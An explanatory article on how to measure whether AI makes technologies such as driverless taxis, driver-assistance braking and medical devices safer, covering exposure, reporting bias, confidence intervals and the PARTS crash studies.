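# Does AI Make Other Technologies Safer? Measuring Its Effect on Accident Rates

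## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

The effect of artificial intelligence (AI) on the safety of another technology is the difference between the number of accidents that happen with the AI in place and the number that would have happened without it over the same period. The comparison is with that second number rather than with zero, because cars, hospitals, factories, power grids and biological laboratories all had accidents before anyone put AI into them. Nobody can observe the second number, so it has to be estimated.

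Driverless taxis show why one figure cannot answer the question. Waymo, the American company that grew out of Google's self-driving car project, reports 0.67 injury crashes per million driverless miles, against an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Yet in spring 2026, more than 100 driverless taxis run by the Chinese company Baidu came to a halt in the city of Wuhan on a single evening (AP, 2026).

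The crash rate is the better guide to an ordinary trip. The Wuhan stop hurt nobody, according to the police, so it would not change an injury rate. But an average per mile does not distinguish between a hundred cars breaking down one by one over a year, which is a nuisance, and a hundred breaking down in the same hour, which can close a road to ambulances.

### Terms

| Term | Meaning | Example |
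|---|---|---|
| Accident | An unintended event that causes injury, death, damage or loss of an essential service | A factory robot breaks a worker's arm |
| Hazard | A condition that can lead to an accident, whether or not one follows | The gate to the robot's cage no longer locks |
| Exposure | The amount of activity during which an accident could happen | 2 million miles of driving, or 500 operations |
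| Accident rate | Accidents divided by exposure | 6 crashes in 2 million miles, or 3 per million |
| Benchmark | The accident rate expected for the same activity without the AI | Human drivers' crash rate on the same streets |
| Net effect | Accidents the AI prevents set against accidents it causes, weighted by severity | Ten dented bumpers avoided, one broken leg added |
| Correlated failure | A failure of many units at about the same time from a shared cause | One bad software update stops every pump of a certain model |

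Engineers also call a correlated failure a common-cause failure. They have long distinguished accidents from hazards. Thomas (2013), in teaching slides on a hazard analysis method, defines an accident by the loss that results, and a hazard as a system state that leads to a loss when the surrounding conditions are bad enough. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* draws the same distinction between "AI incidents" (actual harms) and "AI hazards" (potential dangers).

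Real events can be hard to classify. The Wuhan stop is an accident if a blocked ring road counts as the loss of an essential service. Otherwise it is a near miss, an event that could have become an accident but did not. It is better to decide how to classify such events before counting anything, because an analyst who has seen the counts could easily choose the definition that gives a preferred result.

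### What the AI does, and how it changes accidents

AI does different jobs in these fields. Some programs only flag a problem, such as a shadow on a scan or an overheating transformer, and leave a person to act on it. Automatic emergency braking acts by itself, but only in the last moments before a collision. A driverless taxi does all the driving. Engineers also use a good deal of AI to design parts, write control software or inspect bridges, and this AI doesn't control machines while they run.

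Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed sorting automation by which of four tasks a machine takes over: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A warning system gathers information and does some of the analysis. An emergency brake does all four tasks for a second or so, while a driverless taxi does them all day.

The job an AI system does determines where an investigator should look for accidents. If a warning system misses something, the result depends on whether the person in charge was still watching. An emergency brake can fail to activate when needed or activate on an empty road. When AI runs the process, every mile or hour of operation counts as exposure to accidents. A design tool's mistakes are hard to trace because they can affect every unit built from the design and surface years later, with nothing in the accident record to show that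 AI was involved.

Whatever its job, AI can change the number of accidents in four ways.

AI can remove existing causes of accidents, such as drunk driving. Human drivers "can be impaired or drowsy or suffer lapses in attention", said David Harkey, president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, in its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). In industrial plants and power grids, AI that detects faults early lets crews replace parts before they break.

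*It adds new failures.* *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, guidance from the US agency CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate, covers AI in the computers and controllers that run physical processes. Its examples include models that drift over time until they no longer match the plant, and AI that bypasses a safety process. Some new failures happen when nothing is broken. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes ISO 21448, an international vehicle standard covering systems that work exactly as intended but meet a situation beyond their abilities. After the Wuhan stop, Jack Stilgoe, who studies technology policy at University College London, acknowledged that driverless cars may be safer on average but said they can "still go wrong in completely new ways", as quoted in The Next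 Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026).

*AI changes how users and attackers behave.* Parasuraman and colleagues write that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". IIHS notes that when a car steers and brakes by itself but needs a driver ready to take over, watching is monotonous, attention fades, and many drivers trust the system too much. This decline in checking is called automation complacency. Attackers also adapt, deliberately. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) examined whether AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms were becoming more harmful per attack. It left the case unclassified because the number of attacks is unknown, since attackers do not declare their activity and failed attacks go unreported.

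*AI changes how much of the activity takes place.* If rides become cheap, people take more of them. These extra miles in autonomous vehicles may appear much later than the safety gain and be harder to measure, according to *The AI Safety Paradox* (Coldicutt, Anyamele and colleagues, 2026), a review of 333 sources for the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British engineering-safety charity.

### The net effect as a sum

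Traffic researchers have long split harm on the roads into parts that an analyst can estimate separately. Nilsson (2004), in *Traffic Safety Dimensions and the Power Model*, used exposure, risk and consequence, and the European evaluation guideline in Connected Automated Driving's *Traffic safety* names the same three factors as what determines deaths and injuries. The net effect of AI follows from the same split:

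$$\text{net effect} = \sum_i \left(r_i^{\text{AI}} - r_i^{\text{benchmark}}\right) \times E \times s_i$$

Here *i* is the type of accident, *r* is the accident rate for that type, *E* is the exposure and *s* is the severity of one such accident. A negative total means there is less harm with the AI than without it.

In an invented town, human taxi drivers cover 10 million miles a year and have 4 injury crashes per million miles, or 40 a year. Driverless taxis replace them and have 2 injury crashes per million miles. They are also cheaper, so taxi travel triples to 30 million miles a year. The town now has 60 injury crashes a year, 50% more than before, even though the crash rate has halved.

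Whether the town is safer depends on whether people would have driven the extra 20 million miles anyway. If they would have driven them themselves, also at 4 crashes per million, the 30 million miles would have produced 120 crashes instead of 60, and the sum is (2 − 4) × 30 = −60. If the extra trips are wholly new, the analyst has to add the crashes that the new travel would have brought at the old rate, 4 × 20 = 80, and the total becomes +20. Each answer is correct under its own assumption, but a crash database does not show which assumption is true.

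The fleet might also have a type of accident that the human drivers never had, in which the whole fleet stops once every 10 million miles, or three times a year. If the town council judges one stop to be as bad as five injury crashes, the three stops add 15 to the sum, and the first case's −60 becomes −45. If the weight is 20 per stop, the gain disappears. No measurement can determine that weight. The National Academies similarly say that engineers, companies, regulators and the public have to discuss what counts as tolerable risk, the level of risk that a society accepts, and that the answer differs between settings. A single total also doesn't show who gains and who loses, and Coldicutt and colleagues stress that the people who benefit from AI are often not the people it harms.

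Actual figures also show the total rising while the rate falls. Mengesha and colleagues used data from the American road-safety regulator, which recorded 537 incidents with automated vehicles in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. They estimated that the miles driven rose from about 57 million to about 187 million, so the rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 incidents per million miles. The rate probably did fall, but the size of the fall is uncertain. For 2025 they had to extrapolate the mileage from Waymo's published milestones and a rough guess at Waymo's share of the industry. IIHS also notes that an amendment that took effect in 2025 relaxed a rule under which companies had to log even a scraped undercarriage as a crash. Some of the fall may therefore be due to the change in reporting rules.

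### What different kinds of evidence can establish

The strongest evidence about a rate comes from a randomized trial. Researchers assign the AI at random to, say, half of a group of hospital wards, then compare the two halves. Because the assignment is random, any difference too large to be due to chance can be attributed to the AI. But trials are small and accidents are rare, so researchers usually count a proxy measure, something easier to count than accidents, such as missed diagnoses. A trial in forty wards also can't show what happens once every hospital in a country relies on the same software.

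In a controlled comparison, the analyst doesn't rely on random assignment but finds a similar activity without the AI and corrects for the known differences. IIHS did this for Waymo, excluding crash reports that a human driver would probably never have filed, and found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile, close to the company's own figure. Such a comparison can establish that two rates differ and, if the corrections are good, that the AI is the likely reason, although an unmeasured difference could still make that conclusion wrong.

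A before-and-after count is even weaker. It can show that something changed, but not that the AI caused the change, because new rules, better roads or a milder winter may have arrived in the same year. The fall from 9.4 to 5.4 is a before-and-after comparison, so it has this problem.

A single incident shows that a certain failure can happen, and a good investigation will usually reveal how. It cannot support any claim about a rate, because it comes without an exposure figure.

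Laboratory tests are the weakest evidence about accident rates, because they measure a component under conditions that the tester chose. The National Academies give 97.0% as the accuracy of the best image classifier on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and one error in a billion as a common requirement for safety-critical systems. The classifier's error rate is 30 million times higher than that requirement, but a wrong label need not cause a crash. Engineers surround the camera with radar, laser sensors and fault detection, so the whole system can be far more reliable than its weakest part. The test score alone therefore cannot show whether the accident rate is high or low.

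This ranking is nearly reversed for correlated failures, in which many machines fail at once. One evening in Wuhan gave better evidence of how a fleet can fail than any number of trials on separate cars could. Laboratory tests are also useful here, because researchers can deliberately cut the network connection and see what stops working.

Even a well-designed study is unreliable if its numbers are bad. Mengesha and colleagues grade figures separately, on a scale that runs from direct measurement, through combinations of proxy measures, to expert judgment. They recommend giving no estimate when the experts' plausible range spans more than a factor of a hundred, and they treat that abstention as a finding.

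### Why the answer matters for catastrophic risk

Most accidents in these fields kill few people or nobody, but some of the same technologies could do far more damage. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) call a risk catastrophic when it affects about a tenth of the world's population but leaves room for eventual recovery. They expect AI to add to such risks, mainly by removing bottlenecks. Building a biological weapon or attacking critical infrastructure used to take a team of experts and a lot of money, but a single motivated person might become able to do it with AI's help. They add that competition pushes companies to release systems before testing them adequately, and that complex systems can interact in unexpected ways even when everyone involved means well. Their argument is based mainly on what AI could enable, and only in small part on a record of past disasters, which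 hardly exists for events of this size.

Others expect AI to make dangerous technologies safer. The National Academies committee foresees infrastructure that learns and improves, which "if done correctly" could make American systems more resilient, and robots that take over hazardous work. Beard (2025), in *CISA and partners release guidance on integrating artificial intelligence for operational technology*, reported that Madhu Gottumukkala, then acting director of the American cybersecurity agency CISA, saw "tremendous promise" for the resilience of industrial control systems and asked for matching vigilance. These hopes concern everyday faults, and they apply to catastrophes only if big disasters grow out of small faults that a monitoring system can catch in time. That is plausible for a chemical plant but less so for a pathogen that somebody releases deliberately, where the hopeful case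 has to rest on better detection and defense.

Both camps may be right, because they are talking about different types of accident, and the sum includes both. A change in risk too small to observe can also have a large effect on the sum. Suppose an accident would kill 100 million people, and AI raises its yearly chance by one in 100,000. That adds 1,000 expected deaths a year, enough to cancel a road-safety gain of 1,000 lives a year, but the extra accident would take 100,000 years, on average, to appear in the records.

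## Counting accidents and exposure

To calculate an accident rate, researchers must first decide which events to count. For cars, they might count every contact, or only reportable damage, injuries or deaths. For a power grid or a water plant, the event is usually a loss of service. Mild events are common enough for researchers to compare rates quickly, but whether they are recorded depends heavily on who was involved. Deaths seldom go unrecorded, but a new technology may run for years before there are enough of them to compare.

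The choice of which crashes to count can reverse the result. Companies reported 736 crashes of automated vehicles on American public roads between 2021 and 2024, and IIHS judged that human drivers would probably have reported only 22% of them to the police. Counting only such crashes, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. If the 22% also holds for Waymo alone, comparing all the crashes it reported with human drivers' police-reported crashes would have shown Waymo having about 45% more crashes per mile.

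Comparing self-driving cars with human drivers requires one definition of an accident that fits both records. Airbag deployment is a good candidate because a sensor triggers it whoever is driving. Counting any damage would work poorly, since a company will log a scratched bumper that a private owner ignores. AI can also raise the number of recorded accidents by detecting more of them. A hospital that installs cameras with fall-detecting software will probably log more falls that year, because staff learn of falls that nobody saw.

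### What the reporting systems record

The US government estimates both road deaths and miles driven, so it can calculate a death rate. Deaths fell 2.5% in the first half of 2026 although people drove more miles, according to Automotive Fleet's *U.S. Traffic Fatalities Decline 2.5% in First Half of 2026* (2026), and the death rate was the second-lowest for a half-year in the country's history. The reporting systems that single out AI have no such mileage figure.

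**Automated vehicles.** The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, has required crash reports since 2021. Its current order, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a person supervises. Only companies that the agency names have to report. They must report a crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it and somebody died or went to hospital, an airbag went off, or a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist.

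For automated driving systems, a crash also counts if a vehicle is towed away or property damage exceeds $1,000. Below that sum, the company still has to report the crash if its vehicle hit something or was the only one involved, but not if another car hit it. A crash can also count when the company's vehicle made no contact, if its braking or steering contributed to the collision. The order covers only collisions, so if a hundred driverless taxis stopped in an American city, as they did in Wuhan, and nobody hit anything, no report would be required.

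The crash data that NHTSA publishes do not include exposure. Companies do not have to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel, according to the agency's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* page. IIHS notes that Waymo voluntarily reports its driverless mileage but the other companies do not, so outsiders cannot calculate those companies' crash rates.

In May 2026 the agency declined to add mileage or near misses. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) describes the order as an early-warning mechanism for defects, not a basis for "comparison scorecards", and notes that investigators can ask for mileage when they follow up a case. This approach works for finding defects, but it is much less useful for judging whether a growing fleet is getting safer.

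**Medical devices.** The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of problems with medical devices in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again, and importers and facilities such as hospitals also have reporting duties. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 for a set of 823 AI devices. Two products, a machine that identifies microorganisms and a home blood-glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of them. These may not be the worst products, because nobody recorded how often people used each device, and the two manufacturers may just be more diligent about reporting.

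This gap is older than medical AI. *Device and Patient-Related Complications of Renal Denervation for Uncontrolled Hypertension*, a study of a blood-pressure treatment, could not calculate rates either, because MAUDE has no totals for devices used or procedures performed. Studies of AI devices must also identify the relevant reports. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* searched for manufacturer and device names. Reports can also be incomplete. In Babic and colleagues' sample, 32% lacked the date of the event and all lacked the location.

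American utilities and grid operators report power disturbances to the Department of Energy on a form called OE-417. Reportable events include the loss of service to more than 50,000 customers for an hour and a cyberattack that interrupts operations. The form lists causes such as weather, equipment failure and operator action, so any role AI played would have to be recorded in the written description. Overall exposure is easier to measure, because utilities separately report how many customers they serve and how long the average customer goes without power. An analyst can use these figures to calculate an outage rate, but not separate rates for hours when operators were and were not using an AI tool.

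**Public collections of AI incidents.** Anyone can submit an event to the AI Incident Database, usually with a news article, and editors decide whether to include it. The OECD's monitor uses software to gather news stories and sort them into incidents and hazards. Nobody has a duty to report to either one, so in practice an event gets in because a journalist covered it. Neither collection records exposure. Lists of exploited vulnerabilities (software flaws that attackers are known to have used) and records of laboratory infections also lack this information.

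### Why a rising count is weak evidence about a rate

The number of events in a collection is roughly

$$\text{recorded events} = r \times E \times p$$

where *r* is the accident rate, *E* the exposure and *p* the share of accidents that somebody notices, connects with AI and reports. Suppose that people use a product a million times in its first year, that it causes 100 accidents, and that a tenth of them reach the news. The collection gains 10 entries. Next year people use it four million times, the accident rate halves to 50 per million, and reporters, now interested, pick up a fifth of the accidents. The collection gains 40 entries. The count has quadrupled while the product became twice as safe.

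Compulsory reporting solves much of the problem with *p* but leaves exposure, *E*, unknown. NHTSA expects about 5,425 crash reports a year on automated driving systems, while Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,021 incidents for 2025. If the forecast is right, the count will rise about fivefold, and the reports alone will not show whether mileage rose by more or less.

The series also breaks at June 16, 2025, because of that year's relaxation of the reporting rules. Analysts cannot extend it back before 2021 either. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) explains that the older reports that manufacturers file on deaths and injuries do not identify which vehicles had automation.

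By design, incident collections also record only the harmful part of AI's net effect on accidents. A crash that an emergency brake prevented produces no article and no entry.

### Reporting bias in both directions

A fair comparison of two crash rates requires *p*, the share of crashes reported, to be the same for both. IIHS estimates that around half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported. If a driverless fleet crashed as often as people do but reported everything, it would appear to have twice as many crashes and one and a half times as many injury crashes. Companies have a strong reason to report, because NHTSA can seek penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day. A light knock can also break an expensive sensor and push the damage over the reporting threshold.

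Crash counts for driver assistance have the opposite bias. Most Level 2 cars belong to private owners, and a manufacturer whose cars do not transmit crash data may learn of a crash only if the owner reports it and mentions that the system was on. NHTSA warns that a manufacturer with good data links may report more crashes than one without because it knows about more of them. Ranking manufacturers by crash count may therefore reflect differences in their data links rather than in safety.

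Counts of medical device reports can overstate or understate the harm from AI. Babic and colleagues' sample of MAUDE reports includes two deaths attributed to AI devices, both to the glucose monitor. In one case, the family's account was later clarified to say that the death was unrelated, and in the other, the husband did not indicate that the device was involved. Another report attributed an injury to heart-scan software, but an analyst had made the mistake. Conversely, a system for monitoring patients remotely had only two reports, but both described emergency alerts that never reached the right people.

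Some failures are never reported. Babic and colleagues point out that if a triage tool is useless, doctors may ignore it without filing a malfunction report. They also imagine a program that gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease that only 30 of them have. The program is badly wrong, but a system that collects reports case by case will miss the error, because any one patient with an 80% chance of disease could still be healthy.

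To count an accident involving AI, people also have to realise that AI was involved. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) proposes a method for hospitals to review cases in which AI may have failed, and predicts that reviewers will find more near misses where clinicians recognise AI's part in them. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue that the most consequential AI failures look plausible enough for an organisation to accept them as normal. They do not estimate how common such failures are, and their claim is hard to check against accident records because organisations may not record failures they accept as normal.

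An analyst with two separate lists of accidents can estimate how many are missing from both. Suppose the police in a town know of 100 injury crashes and the hospitals know of 80, with 40 on both lists. The police know of half the hospitals' cases, which suggests that they know of about half of all cases and that the total is about 200. This estimate is too low if serious crashes are more likely to reach both lists, as they usually are. The method also can't identify AI involvement that neither list records.

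### Rules and proposals from 2025 and 2026

NHTSA's order runs for three years from April 2025, and the agency plans to turn it into a permanent regulation. That would give those who want mileage reporting another chance to ask for it. Through a separate planned rule, listed in the federal agenda on the Office of Management and Budget's website, NHTSA would seek comment on how to assess automated driving. It also intends to identify metrics "to track safety outcomes". These could include exposure, but the published summary does not commit NHTSA to including it.

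Babic and colleagues propose that medical device manufacturers tell the FDA every three months if they have substantially changed the training data or the conditions of use. These reports would record changes in the AI that individual accident reports don't show, but not how often people use each device.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) used existing systems for reporting aircraft incidents, vaccine reactions and cyberattacks as examples for reporting harm from AI. In September 2025, California then passed a law that requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office. The law does not require a factory or hospital that builds such a model into its equipment to record AI involvement in its accidents.

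### How much data is enough

Even a perfect record leaves uncertainty due to chance. If accidents happen independently and at a steady rate, the number in a given amount of activity follows the Poisson distribution:

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{-\mu}\mu^k}{k!}, \qquad \mu = r \times E$$

Here *k* is the number of accidents observed and μ is the number expected on average. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of μ reasonably compatible with the count. If μ were at the lower end, the probability of seeing *k* or more accidents would be 2.5%, and if it were at the upper end, the probability of seeing *k* or fewer would be 2.5%. Dividing both ends by the exposure turns them into rates.

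| Accidents observed | 95% interval for the expected number |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.7 |
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| 5 | 1.6 to 11.7 |
| 7 | 2.8 to 14.4 |
| 15 | 8.4 to 24.7 |
| 64 | 49.3 to 81.7 |
| 100 | 81.4 to 121.6 |

For a larger count *k*, the interval extends roughly 2/√*k* of the count on either side, or about 20% for 100 accidents and 40% for 25. Halving the relative uncertainty therefore takes four times as many accidents.

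IIHS attributed 64 police-reportable crashes to Waymo's driverless operation over about 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million miles, with an interval from 0.99 to 1.63. The 68% reduction implies a human rate of around 4 per million miles, so chance is not a believable explanation for the difference. The interval is based on the count alone, so it cannot account for mistakes in deciding which crashes to include.

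Many studies have far fewer events. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) tested a tool that warns clinicians about possible errors. Over ten weeks there were seven patient safety reports in the group with the AI and five in the group without it. If both groups saw equal numbers of patients, the true rate with the AI could be anywhere from about 60% lower than the rate without it to more than five times as high. These figures therefore don't show whether the tool made patients safer or less safe.

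The formula also fails when accidents are not independent. The taxis in Wuhan stopped together, so counting them as 100 events would produce a very narrow interval around an estimate based on one evening. They should count as one event that affected 100 vehicles.

A record with no accidents at all has its own shortcut, the "rule of three". If the rate is *r* and the exposure *n*, the probability of seeing nothing is *e*<sup>−*rn*</sup>. Setting this equal to 5% gives

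$$r = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If no events occur in *n* units of exposure, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/*n*. (The table uses 3.7 instead of 3 because its 95% intervals are two-sided, with 2.5% at each end.) If a surgical robot has completed 500 operations without injuring anyone, its true injury rate could be as high as one patient in 167.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, made this arithmetic famous in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The American death rate was then 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no worse, a fleet would have to cover 3 ÷ 1.09 × 100 million miles, or about 275 million, without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far. One death along the way would raise the requirement to about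 435 million miles. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, showing that their death rate was lower would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the same fleet.

The study appeared when companies had small test fleets, and it concluded that test driving alone could not prove the cars safe before they went on sale. The smaller figure now looks achievable. Mengesha and colleagues roughly estimate that automated vehicles in the United States drove 187 million miles in 2025 alone. At that pace, 11 billion miles would still take 59 years. Injury rates can be assessed much sooner. Human drivers have about 77 injuries per 100 million miles, and after 3.9 million miles a fleet with none could show that its rate was no higher. Most claims about driverless safety therefore concern injuries, which leaves the death rate less certain.

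### When the software changes

All these calculations assume that the same driver drove every mile. A human driver changes slowly, but a company can replace the software in all its cars overnight. Suppose all American automated vehicles ran the same program, and a new version came out every two months. At the 2025 pace, each version would cover about 31 million miles. Even if nobody died, the rule of three would put the upper limit at 9.6 deaths per 100 million miles, about nine times the human rate in the RAND study.

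Combining data from all versions gives more miles but can hide a bad update. For example, a fleet might have 100 injuries in 100 million miles on the old version and 15 in 5 million on the new one. The combined rate is 1.1 per million miles, barely above the old version's 1.0. But the new version's own rate is 3 per million, with an interval from 1.7 to 4.9, so it is almost certainly worse.

A compromise is to give the old version's miles partial credit. If the old version has driven 250 million miles without a death and the new one 25 million, the upper limit on the death rate is 1.1 per 100 million miles with full credit, 2 with half credit, and 12 with none. The right amount of credit depends on how similar the two versions are, which can't be determined from the accident record. Engineers can get some evidence of similarity by running the new software on recorded situations that the old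 version handled, including its crashes. A new map label should probably get nearly full credit, and a newly trained driving model much less.

Better still, the company can install the update in a randomly chosen part of the fleet and run both versions on the same streets in the same weeks. Deaths will be too rare to compare, but a large rise in injuries or hard braking should show up before the rest of the fleet gets the update.

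Outsiders often cannot make this comparison. NHTSA's form asks for the version of the automation, but companies may claim that it is confidential, and if the agency agrees, the public file leaves it out. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* notes that hospital investigators may not know which version of a model they have either, especially when a vendor controls the tool and updates it often. Sometimes old evidence becomes weaker even though the tool has not changed. Babic and colleagues give the example of a tool that moves from New York to California, where patients have different chronic conditions, so a good record in one state is weaker evidence about the other.

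## Choosing a comparison: driver-assistance systems

Measuring how AI changed an accident rate requires a benchmark to compare it with. Driver-assistance systems are a good example for learning how to choose one, because millions of cars with and without them share the same roads.

Besides automatic emergency braking, driver-assistance systems include several that help with steering or speed. Lane departure warning alerts a driver who drifts out of the lane, lane keeping briefly steers the car back, and lane centering steers continuously. Adaptive cruise control holds a set distance from the car ahead. Partial automation combines lane centering with adaptive cruise control while the driver watches.

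Whether emergency braking counts as AI depends on the design. The decision to brake can follow a fixed rule, such as braking when the time left before a collision falls below a set limit. If the car ahead is 20 meters away and the gap is closing at 10 meters per second, that time is two seconds. Recognizing a pedestrian in a camera image usually takes machine learning, in which software learns from labelled examples. The large crash studies record which cars have emergency braking, not how their software works. They therefore measure the effect of automation that senses and acts, and the share of that effect due to machine learning is unknown.

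### Four designs and what can mislead in each

A before-and-after comparison is the simplest design, but it mixes the effect of driver assistance with the effects of everything else that changed. In 2020, for example, lockdowns reduced traffic and crashes in the United States, regardless of what equipment the cars had.

Comparing equipped with unequipped cars in the same years avoids that problem, but people who choose a driver-assistance system may drive differently from those who don't. Suppose careful drivers have 2 crashes per million miles and everyone else has 4. If careful drivers make up three quarters of the people who buy an optional system and one quarter of those who don't, the equipped cars will have 2.5 crashes per million miles and the others 3.5. The system will appear to prevent 29% of crashes even if it does nothing. The option may also come in a package with better headlights,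 and any crashes the headlights prevent would then be counted as prevented by the system.

Manufacturers add a system to different models in different years, so a staggered-introduction study can compare models that have it with similar models that don't yet. Suppose one model gets emergency braking and its rear-end crash rate falls from 10 to 6, while the rate for a similar model without it falls from 10 to 9 over the same years. The analyst attributes 3 points of the 4-point drop to emergency braking. This is right only if both rates would otherwise have changed by the same amount, but a redesign that adds emergency braking often adds other features too.

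In a randomized trial, a carmaker would activate the system in a randomly chosen half of its new cars, so careful buyers would be no more likely than others to have it. But the company would have to withhold automatic braking that it believes saves lives, and drivers who know which half they are in may behave differently. Some drivers will also turn the system off, so the trial would measure the effect of having it rather than using it.

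### Quasi-induced exposure

Most crash databases don't record how far each car has travelled. A method called quasi-induced exposure estimates exposure from the crashes themselves. The analyst counts relevant crashes, which the system should prevent, and control crashes, which it cannot affect. For emergency braking, the relevant crashes are those in which the car runs into the back of another, and the control crashes are those in which another vehicle runs into the back of it. Any car in traffic can be hit from behind, so cars that are driven more should have more control crashes.

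Suppose equipped cars have 100 relevant and 400 control crashes, and unequipped cars have 200 and 400. The ratio of relevant to control crashes is 0.25 with the system and 0.50 without it:

$$\text{reduction} = 1 - \frac{100/400}{200/400} = 1 - \frac{0.25}{0.50} = 50\%$$

If people had driven the equipped cars half as far, the counts would have been about 50 and 200. The ratio would still be 0.25, so the analyst doesn't need to know the mileage.

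The method assumes that the system does not change the number of control crashes, and that those crashes reflect exposure equally well in both groups. If emergency braking made cars stop so abruptly that others hit them from behind more often, equipped cars would have more control crashes. Their ratio would then fall, making a harmful side effect look like a benefit.

Careful drivers still distort the comparison. They seldom run into the car ahead, but other people hit them about as often as they hit anyone else, so careful drivers have a low ratio with or without the system. Analysts try to correct for this with details from police reports, such as the driver's age and whether the driver was distracted, but those details are incomplete. In August 2026 IIHS reported that police usually fail to note when a driver was using a phone.

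### The PARTS studies

The largest studies of this kind come from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), which American regulators and carmakers set up in 2018. According to NHTSA's *PARTS* page, the US Department of Transportation pays for it and MITRE, a non-profit, analyzes the data. Every member must agree to each decision, so a single carmaker can block a study. PARTS publishes only pooled results, which do not show how any one manufacturer's cars performed.

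PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) uses equipment records from nine carmakers, covering 98 million vehicles. MITRE matched the records by vehicle identification number with 21.2 million police-reported crashes in 16 states between 2016 and 2023. This identified 7.7 million vehicles that had crashed, of which 2.1 million had been in a relevant or control crash.

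Cars with emergency braking had 115,248 relevant crashes and 364,432 control crashes, while cars without it had 467,649 and 618,350. The ratio of relevant to control crashes was therefore 58% lower for cars with emergency braking. PARTS then adjusted for the driver, weather, road, speed limit, vehicle type and model year using logistic regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others fixed. This lowered the estimated reduction to 49%.

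The table compares results from the raw counts with adjusted results. The two injury columns come from PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (November 2025). Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| System | All crashes, raw counts | All crashes, adjusted | Moderate or worse injury | Serious or fatal injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | 58% | 49% (48 to 50) | 55% (54 to 57) | 42% (36 to 47) |
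| Pedestrian emergency braking | 26% | 9% (3 to 14) | 8% (2 to 13) | 10% (2 to 18) |
| Lane departure warning only | 8% | 2% (−1 to 5) | 5% (−1 to 9) | No clear effect |
| Warning and lane keeping | 32% | 5% (3 to 8) | 9% (5 to 13) | No clear effect |
| Warning, lane keeping and lane centering | 40% | 4% (1 to 8) | 11% (5 to 16) | 12% (1 to 21) |

For pedestrian braking, the relevant crashes are frontal collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside cars. In that row, "all crashes" covers only those with a reported injury. For the lane systems, the relevant crashes are those in which a single vehicle leaves the road.

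After adjustment, emergency braking keeps most of its apparent benefit, so a factor missing from the police reports would need a very large effect to explain what remains. Lane centering loses nine tenths of its apparent benefit. The remaining benefit of 4% could easily be too high or too low if the adjustment is slightly wrong, and the narrow interval does not account for that. Control crashes are also a poorer measure of exposure for lane systems, because cars tend to run off the road on fast rural roads, while rear-end collisions tend to happen elsewhere. Drivers often switch lane systems off, but PARTS records only the equipment the car left the factory with.

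The 9% estimate for pedestrian braking is fragile for the same reason. It is also based on only 4,168 relevant crashes among equipped cars, too few to tell whether the system works less well at night.

The injury study used the same control crashes at every severity level and changed only which relevant crashes it counted. If it had compared serious relevant crashes only with serious control crashes, it would have missed the crashes that emergency braking made minor. PARTS suggests that emergency braking prevents a smaller share of the worst crashes because many of them involve high speeds or impaired drivers. It could not produce a stable estimate for deaths alone and plans to use a national database of fatal crashes instead.

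Emergency braking seems to have improved. The estimated reduction rose from 46% for model years 2015–2017 to 52% for 2021–2023. The later figure relies on an extra assumption, because few new cars lacked the system by then. PARTS measured how the crash ratio changed from one model year to the next among unequipped cars built in 2015–2019, assumed that the trend continued, and subtracted it. For moderate or worse injuries, the estimate rose from 49% to 58%, but PARTS describes this rise as statistically significant in one chapter of its report and not significant in another.

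This trend is also evidence against careful buyers explaining the result. When emergency braking was an expensive option, the people who bought it may have been unusually careful. As it became standard, everyone who bought a new car got it, so any effect due to careful buyers should have shrunk. The comparison will get harder to repeat, because soon only old cars will lack emergency braking. In December 2026 IIHS reported that carmakers had completed their voluntary commitment to install it, the last stage of which covered vehicles of 8,501 to 10,000 pounds.

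The reductions varied considerably around the average. PARTS estimated smaller reductions in the dark, on wet or curved roads, for heavier vehicles, and when the vehicle ahead was a motorcycle or a large truck. Vehicle models that failed a government braking test also did worse on the road, so in this case a closed-track test did help predict crashes.

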